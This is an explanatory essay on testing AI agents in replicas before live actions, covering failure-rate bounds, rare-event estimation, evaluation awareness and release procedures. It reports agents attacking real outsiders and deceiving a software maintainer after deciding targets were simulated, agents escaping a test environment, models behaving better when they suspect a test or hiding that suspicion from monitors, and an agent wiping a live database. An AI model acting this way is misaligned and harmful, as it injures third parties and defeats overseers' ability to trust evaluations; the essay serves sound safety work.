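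The average success rate across a mixture of tasks isn't enough to calculate how often an agent would succeed several times in a row. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 98 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other two. Its average is 98 percent, and so is the share of tasks on which it would succeed ten times in a row. If it had a 98 percent chance on every task, that share would be 82 percent. The operator can find out which kind of agent they have by repeating each task. They can avoid giving the agent two tasks that it always fails, but they can't use the same approach to prevent failures that could happen on any task.

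*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as a separate measure from capability, because more capable agents aren't necessarily more reliable.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes *n* rehearsals without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find which failure rates the result rules out, set that chance to 5 percent:

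(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such series would be clean. The operator can therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
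|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first two figures come from the exact equation, because the shortcut works only for small failure rates. After 300 clean runs, an agent could still get about 100 of its next 10,000 deletions wrong. Reaching one in a million takes 3 million rehearsals. At five minutes each, they would take 28 years on one replica, or about ten days on a thousand.

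The bound assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the operator copies the database on 30 different days and rehearses ten times on each copy. If success depends entirely on the state of the data, the ten runs on each copy will all succeed or all fail. The operator then has 30 independent results instead of 300, and the bound is nearly 10 percent.

It also assumes that the agent stays the same. If the operator corrects the agent's instructions after a failed run, or the model version changes, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier successes belong to a different agent.

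The rehearsed conditions must also have the same distribution as the live ones. When Järviniemi and colleagues first built their test settings, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, and they had to alter the settings, though not the models, before they could study it. Likewise, a clean record on a quiet Sunday database may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave on Monday, and a model that recognises a replica may behave better there than it would live.

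Finally, the bound covers only failures that the pass criteria detect. If they detect half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs support a bound of 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Adding the replica's errors

The bound so far applies to the agent in the replica, which may respond differently from the live system. Suppose that each response differs from the live one with probability at most *e*, given that everything before it matched, and that the task takes *T* steps. Now imagine the same agent running in both places, with the same starting conditions and the same random choices. The two runs stay identical until a response differs, and the chance that none differs in *T* steps is at least (1 − *e*)ᵀ. Only in the remaining cases can the live run fail where the replica run succeeded, so

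live risk ≤ replica risk + 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ.

If the replica gives the wrong response at 2 percent of steps (*e* = 0.02) and the task takes 40 steps, (1 − *e*)ᵀ is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.446. The replica's errors therefore add about 55 percentage points to the upper bound on the live failure rate. After 300 clean rehearsals, the operator can conclude only that the live failure rate is no higher than about 56 percent.

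Such a bound is often too loose to use because it counts every difference as a disaster. Most differences, such as a slightly later timestamp in a reply, won't change what the agent deletes. If only one in 20 differences could affect the outcome, the relevant *e* would be 0.1 percent and the added risk about 4 points. To use that lower figure, the operator needs evidence that the other differences are harmless. Even an odd timestamp could matter if it lets the agent recognize that it is in a replica.

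To add no more than one percentage point over 40 steps, *e* must be below about 0.025 percent, or one wrong response in 4,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 12,000 comparisons with the live system with no relevant mismatches. Reducing *T* is often easier. If the agent stops after preparing a file of delete commands, the operator can check that file and run it as a plan rehearsal, and the 40 steps that produced it no longer add to this risk.

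### Two arguments from 1993

Software engineers argued over how much testing can show long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this limit averages ten billion hours between failures, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

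Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

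Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each later fault therefore takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

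Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a long period without failures justifies. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000, but only a 10 percent chance that it will last another 9,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

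Combining several programs solves this problem only if they fail independently, as with Sizewell B's two protection systems. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would allow. Tests can't rule out rare joint failures either. If two programs fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it.

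These arguments concern extremely low failure rates, and most operators of AI agents don't need rates that low. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than one deletion in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If each run takes five minutes, 100 replicas working in parallel could finish them in about a day.

Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting even their billion-to-one requirement takes only 1.32 years of testing. Agents act rarely enough to benefit from this exception, but rehearsals are slow. At five minutes per test, meeting the same requirement would take almost 4,000 years on one replica, or about four years on a thousand.

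Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers could show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether testers can recognise a wrong answer.

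### Evidence from outside the test

An operator can combine a rehearsal with other evidence, such as the agent's record on similar jobs. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of evidence in 1993. If all *n* systems produced by a development method have succeeded, someone who began with no opinion should give the next one a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success, which is 90 percent after eight successes. A good record followed by clean tests supports more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the improvement would not be dramatic.

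The past cases must also resemble the new one, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar they are. A thousand correct refunds are some evidence that an agent will handle its next refund correctly, but weak evidence that it will handle its first bulk deletion correctly. That evidence is weaker still if the provider has since changed the model.

Proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers can't prove that a language model will choose the right payment, but they may be able to prove that a small program between the model and the bank rejects every payment above $1,000 or to an unlisted account, whatever the model does. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof can contain mistakes, and that the formal description it relies on may not match the real program and its surroundings. Even if the proof is correct, the program would still allow a mistaken payment of $900 to a listed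 supplier.

### Sampling the dangerous cases

Operators can learn more from the same number of runs by choosing which cases to rehearse. In stratified sampling, they divide jobs into kinds and test each kind separately. Suppose 5 percent of deletion jobs involve shared billing, and a mistake costs $10,000 in those jobs and $100 in any other. A random set of 300 jobs would include about 15 with shared billing. If all 15 succeed, the failure rate for shared-billing jobs could still be 18 percent, which would add $90 to the average loss per job.

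If the operator instead rehearses 150 jobs of each kind and all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate for shared-billing jobs falls to 2 percent, and the possible loss from them falls to $10. The possible loss from other jobs rises only from about $1 to $2. This method depends on the operator knowing which differences between jobs are dangerous. If the danger is accounts with foreign addresses, dividing jobs by billing won't reveal it.

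Another approach, importance sampling, uses an altered agent that fails more often. Suppose the altered agent makes a wrong deletion in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the original agent is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those outputs. Each failure then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated rate for the original agent is one in 100,000.

Angell and colleagues altered their models by adjusting the internal signals that make a model refuse harmful requests. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the main danger is that the altered model may seldom produce a kind of failure that the original does produce. The estimate then becomes highly unstable or collapses, even if the altered model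 produces many other failures.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get their altered model by reversing safety training. In their main example, they trained a small model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically found no failures before or after training, so the researchers couldn't use them to show that the training had helped. ALE compares the two versions' token probabilities and pushes the model in the opposite direction to the training until failures become common. It then measures the altered model's failure rate and uses it to estimate the rates of the original two.

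In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct measurement. To estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, it needed at most about 1,000 labelled runs, plus an unlabelled scan that takes little compute. It also requires the token probabilities of both versions. *Proxy Confidence* notes that commercial services hide these, so a developer can use the method on its own model, but its customers usually can't. The main example is a single line of code, which is much simpler than a 40-step task with live tools.

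### Forecasting from near misses

Clean runs can also differ in how close they came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. Some queries will have higher probabilities than others, even if none produces that behaviour in the test.

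The forecast extends the trend among the riskiest queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and the method assumes it will shrink by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of −2.25, or a probability of 0.6 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 would reach about 2 percent. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

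In a test on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries forecast too low a value 72 percent of the time.

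The tests most relevant to agents were about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions and never took the actions. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when conditions change.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60. They explain that the method works only if the trend continues unchanged beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If a planted instruction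 appears in one live email in 100,000 and in none of 1,000 rehearsals, a forecast based on the ordinary emails won't account for it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the trend. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent crossing a simulated grid with rare traps. The training also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training aimed directly at that risk. But it changes the agent, so an operator who adopts it has to repeat the earlier rehearsals.

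## Agents that detect a replica, or mistake the live system for one

A failure rate measured in a replica applies to live work only if the agent behaves the same way in both places. An engineered controller normally does. An autopilot on a test bench responds to a voltage the same way whether or not a real sensor produced it, unless somebody has programmed it to treat tests differently. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to run the full emissions controls only during official tests. An inspector who reads the program can find a rule like that.

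A language model can recognise a replica without being given a rule for doing so. Its training text includes descriptions of software tests, demonstration accounts and AI evaluations, so it may notice that every customer is called John Doe, or that every outside connection fails, and conclude that it is in a test. It may then behave better than it would live and pass a rehearsal that it should have failed. The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent that takes the live system for a replica may do things it would otherwise avoid, because it believes nobody can get hurt.

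*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two suspicions that can distort a test. An agent may become careless if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, so the test overstates how badly it would behave live, but thinking that somebody is checking its conduct may make it careful, so the test understates this.

Plan rehearsals avoid most of this problem because the commands are already fixed, whatever the agent suspected when it wrote them. A command file can still behave differently in the replica and the live system if it contains a condition, such as a check of the server's name before each deletion, so a reviewer should look for such conditions. An agent rehearsal has no file to inspect, so the operator needs another way to find out whether the agent thought it was in the replica or the live system.

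### Three ways to measure suspicion

The usual way to check whether an agent has detected a replica is to have a second language model read the agent's reasoning (the text it writes before acting) and flag any remark about being tested. This misses whatever the agent doesn't write down. Some developers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent. Anyone who read only the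 models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths.

The second method is to ask the model, either after a task whether it was a test, or which of two records came from a test. Testers need live records for comparison, because a model that labels 45 percent of tests as tests can barely tell the difference if it also labels 40 percent of live sessions as tests. The question itself may also suggest the idea to the model. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise a test when prompted, but not that it did so while working. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and prompted recognition as probably closer to an upper bound.

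The third method is to look for awareness in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. Checking whether a probe works is difficult, because nobody knows which tests the model really recognised.

Donnelly and colleagues got around this by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tested whether three kinds of tool, without any information about the symbol's meaning, could predict from earlier activations when it would appear. Each tool's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen answer with the symbol above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four sets of prompts, the best tools of each kind had median scores of 0.63, 0.66 and 0.72, and none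 was reliable on all four.

The experiment covers one specially trained model, which responded mainly to exam-like questions. On two sets of agent tasks, it rarely produced the symbol even when it was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. The result is a reason not to rely on existing probes, but it is weak evidence about how well they would work on agents. Most operators couldn't use a probe anyway, because companies that sell access to their models don't usually expose the activations.

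### Whether suspicion changes what an agent does

Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes how the agent acts. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured both suspicion and behaviour in eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task combines an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, a robot is asked to make a buffer solution, but the two bottles on the bench contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine gas when mixed.

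Alt presented each task in six settings. In the four single-turn settings, the model gives one answer, such as advice about what a robot should do. In the two closed-loop settings, the model issues one command at a time and sees the result, and in one of these it controls a simulated robot arm. Early versions of the tasks often made models suspect a test because the danger appeared immediately, so Alt added one or two routine jobs before the danger appeared.

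In dangerous tasks with readable reasoning, Alt found signs that models suspected an evaluation in 19 percent of single-turn episodes and 6 percent of closed-loop ones. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39 percent of those where it didn't. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion.

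The gap could come from combining the settings rather than from suspicion making the model safer, because unsafe actions were much more common in closed-loop settings, where suspicion was rarer. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 20 percent of 400 single-turn episodes and 70 percent of 200 closed-loop ones, whether or not it is suspicious. If it is suspicious in 160 of the single-turn episodes and 20 of the closed-loop ones, its overall unsafe rate is 26 percent with suspicion and 41 percent without. These hypothetical figures produce a gap of the same size even though suspicion has no effect.

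Alt found that awareness of being tested did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one run of the bleach task, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response. It then wrote, "But the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. An agent that recognises a test can still misjudge what the testers want.

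If suspicion did cause the whole gap, its effect on rehearsal results would depend on how often it arose. An agent with a live unsafe rate of 39 percent would have a rate of 36 percent in the replica if it were suspicious in a fifth of rehearsals, and 24 percent if it were suspicious in all of them. Occasional suspicion would therefore cause only a modest error, but a replica that always aroused suspicion could make an agent look much safer than it is.

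Other evidence is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on a model's answers. Visible reasoning also isn't always a faithful account of why a model acted. In SayDo, the visible reasoning was complete only for the open models. The summaries Alt saw of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of awareness, and Alt saw too little reasoning from the two GPT models to draw a conclusion.

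The setting had a much larger effect than suspicion seems to have had. Across the six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent when Alt asked what an imagined robot should do to 47 percent when the model controlled the simulated arm. The three open models accounted for the increase. In 73 percent of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the danger before acting. Asking an agent what it would do therefore can't replace a rehearsal.

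### Cues from the task and cues from the surroundings

An agent may suspect a test because of its task or its environment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage in four models from 2025. The tests ran in software that closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a language model playing the user and writing the tools' replies.

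To isolate cues that came from the surroundings, the researchers took tasks that AISI's own staff had given Claude Code in ordinary work and reran them in the imitation. They showed models a real record and an imitation record and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The same models recognised the imitation record much more often when it came from a sabotage scenario, and they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject as reasons.

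Cues from the task may be unavoidable in that kind of research, because it tests situations that models rarely meet in real work. A rehearsal has the advantage that the agent gets the same job it is about to do live. Any suspicion the job itself raises should therefore arise in both places, and only the surroundings can make the agent more suspicious in one than in the other. The disadvantage is that the agent may still be suspicious when it reaches the live system.

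Ahlqvist and colleagues went further by running the model inside the real deployment software. Their system, DISH, starts Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI and intercepts the traffic between that program and the model. The model receives the program's real instructions and tool descriptions, but another model still makes up what the tools return. Each tested model then compared records of these tests with records of real use, and the researchers counted how often it picked the test as more realistic. A score of 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

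Using the real software raised that score from 9 to 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but four other models reached only 2 or 3 percent with it. In another method, a copy of the tested model criticised each simulated reply before it was used. Combining the two methods gave the best score for every model, though GPT-5.5 still reached only 9 percent. Even when the simulations started from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and each re-creation was compared with its original, neither method alone reached 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

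These scores suggest that matching the software helps but isn't enough. They probably understate how convincing a fork of a live database would be, because a fork returns real rows and these tests returned invented ones. But the isolation rule requires dummy credentials and a blocked network, and being unable to reach any outside server is an obvious clue for an agent. OpenAI's simulated deployments avoided many such cues in chat, but they don't show whether an isolated copy of a company's systems could do the same.

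In simulated tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's later models took far fewer harmful actions than its Mythos 5. They also suspected much more often that the test was about their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

### When the target was real

The opposite mistake came to light on 28 July 2026, when UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

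In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source software project and deceived its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of discovering the behaviour, but it had begun three days earlier.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at their most capable, so the agents had not broken out of anything. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault too.

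Two other companies disclosed similar events that summer. In one set of tests, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Willison, 2026).

AISI initially wrote that it could not be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. The model had called the people it targeted "personas" and described them as part of the exercise. It may have made an honest mistake, or it may have reached that conclusion because doing so let it continue the work. The difference matters to an operator because better information would correct an honest mistake but might not change a conclusion reached for the second reason.

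### What the model answered and what it did

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in an investigation that AISI published in November 2026. An agent on a long job periodically writes a summary of its work, then continues from that summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the incident and replaced its misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue the task in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

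With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the task. But when it had a task to finish, it continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The agent's arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It treated instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project's files as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial. In a few answers it argued that different websites agreed on the date because the simulation was so good. An agent that reasons this way can't learn that it is on the live system, because it treats realistic details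 as evidence of a good simulation.

All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was to complete the task. They think training may have rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its work, whether or not the evidence supported them, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also names motivated reasoning as a cause of the incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions.

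Mistaking a live system for a replica can't fully explain the attacks. TechSpot reports that in Anthropic's own incidents, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was probably real, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was unrelated to the exercise.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers.

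The researchers also built 100 new simulated challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often eight models tried to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason given for not attacking | Runs in which it stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted | 89% |
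| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so longer tests might have found a higher rate.

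These follow-up tests were themselves replicas, so their rates may differ from those in live systems. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may be too high, because the model usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the original incident for that reason. The newest Anthropic models' scores may be too low, because those models often suspected that their conduct was being tested. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, where a simulated target is quite plausible, so the rates don't show how often an agent doing office work would make the same mistake.

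Models sometimes mistake live work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reported signs that the model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal deployment traffic. Suppose a company runs 9,900 live agent sessions and 100 rehearsals, and its agent says it is in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the live sessions and 20 percent of the rehearsals. The agent would be wrong about 75 times and right 20 times. Nearly four in five of its claims would be false because live sessions are so much more common.

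### A live database in the wrong field

An agent can also treat a live system as disposable without any belief about it. The day AISI discovered its incident, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records the case, based on the developer's own report on Reddit.

The developer had given the agent access to the live database and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, the agent's version of Prisma replays all earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow address,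 and Prisma wiped all 22 tables.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the agent as having mistaken the live system for a temporary one. Prisma did treat the live database as disposable because of the address it received, but no published reasoning shows that the agent itself thought the database was a test copy. The agent may have known that the address was live and misunderstood what the setting did. It later told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

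A rehearsal could have exposed this error if it had run the agent's exact command and redirected the live address to a copy of the database. The operator would have seen the copy lose its 22 tables. If the operator had instead set a proper shadow address in the replica, the command would have worked and the rehearsal would have passed.

Madden's company makes Prisma, whose new version plans changes without connecting to any database, so nobody can put a live address in the wrong field. This removes that danger whether or not the agent mistakes the live database for a replica. Madden acknowledges that an agent with the live password could still connect in some other way.

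### Weighing the remedies

More realistic replicas are the most obvious remedy for an agent that behaves better when it notices a test. They reduce the suspicion the agent expresses, but an operator can't easily confirm that they have removed it, because the agent may just have stopped mentioning it. Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. When Ahlqvist and colleagues refined their simulated replies for GPT-5.5, a score for how well the test kept to its intended subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. This should be less of a problem when rehearsing a specific job, because the job is fixed.

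Making a replica more realistic can also make it less isolated. AISI wanted its agents to work under the same conditions as a human attacker, so it gave them access to the open internet, which allowed them to reach real people. Operators should keep the network closed, even if the agent may then recognise the replica, because a later check can still catch a misleading rehearsal but nobody can recall a message sent to a stranger.

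Excellent replicas may even make an agent more likely to mistake the live system for a replica. If it has often worked in copies that look exactly like the live system, a realistic appearance no longer gives it reason to believe a system is live.

An easier step is to give the agent the same interface in both settings, with identical software, instructions, tool names and server addresses, and change only where its requests go. This removes the most obvious clues, such as a tool called "test_delete", and lets the agent's commands run live without editing. The evidence from DISH suggests that many models will still find clues in the content. A bigger problem is that people lose those clues too, and a tired engineer may approve a live deletion thinking it is a trial. The approval screen should therefore clearly show which system the action will reach, even though the agent's own interface doesn't.

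Developers could also train agents to treat every setting as real. If that worked, it would deal with both problems, because the agent would take the same care everywhere. Just telling the agent that a system is live isn't enough. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were deployed, but the models still judged 15 to 55 percent of the interactions to be evaluations, depending on the model and the writing style.

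Training might affect an agent more deeply than an instruction does, but it might also only teach the agent to keep quiet about its suspicions. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately trained their model not to write about evaluations, and it kept marking its answers with the symbol. A developer who rewarded a model for never calling its surroundings fake could get the same result by accident, and would lose a useful warning sign.

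Treating everything as real could also make an agent useless for legitimate tests, such as those that require it to attack a practice network. A better rule would permit the agent to act on the systems named in its task and on nothing else, real or simulated. The maintainer in AISI's incident would have been off limits under that rule, even if fictional. The rule doesn't require the agent to believe anything false, but it works only if the agent follows it, and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a written instruction not to attack.

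The remaining option is to let the surrounding system, rather than the agent, determine what is live. In a replica, the isolation rule does this. On the live system, the agent could hold a credential that lets it read records but not delete them, so it couldn't remove customers even if it decided they were fictional.

People set up the surrounding system, and they make mistakes. Anthropic labeled an environment as having no internet access when it did, and the developer's settings let a live address pass as a disposable one. Still, an operator can test a restriction on credentials or network traffic before the agent starts work, whereas nothing reveals that a label in a prompt is false until an agent acts on it.

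Enforcement therefore seems the best protection against an agent that mistakes the live system for a replica, with training as a further layer. Enforcement should depend on what the agent does and where its requests go, because the agent's explanation may rest on the same mistake as its action. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack in one of the company's incidents because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

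Enforcement is much less effective against an agent that behaves better in the replica than in the live system. To detect this, an operator can compare the agent's choices in rehearsals with its choices on similar live jobs, starting with jobs that are easy to undo. If the agent asks for confirmation before 30 percent of bulk edits in the replica but only 10 percent of comparable live edits, its rehearsals make it look more careful than it is, even if it never mentions a test.

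## Releasing a rehearsed action into the live system

A company uses an agent to delete the accounts of customers who owe nothing and haven't logged in for three years. On Monday, the agent's query matches 14,200 accounts in a copy of the database. The deletion succeeds there, and the operator asks a manager to approve the live deletion. The manager approves it on Wednesday, but by then the same query matches 14,950 accounts in the live database.

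The increase of 750 is the net result of two changes since Monday. Another 790 accounts have passed three years without a login, many of them from a promotion that ended three years ago, and 40 accounts no longer qualify because their owners have logged in or placed an order. Nobody has rehearsed or reviewed deleting the 790, and deleting the 40 would now be a mistake.

### The release procedure

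The following steps protect both groups:

1. Record the rehearsed actions exactly. The record lists the 14,200 account numbers, because the text of a query can stay the same while its matches change.
2. Show a reviewer the resulting changes. The manager sees which accounts and related records disappeared from the replica, as well as the command.
3. Bind the approval to that record. It covers this list, once, until a set time. Editing the list cancels it.
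4. Recheck the live state. The operator finds that 40 accounts on the list no longer qualify.
5. Execute the recorded actions. The database tests each account again in the same operation that deletes it.
6. Compare each live response with the rehearsed one. If deleting an account removed two rows in the replica, it should remove two rows live.
7. Stop if there is a difference that nobody has approved, and find the cause before continuing.

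Recording is harder when an agent works by clicking through an application. *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that turns a successful run into a small program, such as one for adding a contact on a phone. The program can repeat the task without calling the language model. Before each click, it checks that the live screen matches the pattern expected at that point.

### What reviewers notice

The manager can't realistically read the whole list, which would take almost 20 hours at five seconds per account. The operator therefore has to choose what to show, and many existing tools do this badly. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Previews of the changes and summaries of a whole plan give reviewers more information.

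*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

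Reviewers can miss even an obvious danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through, saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

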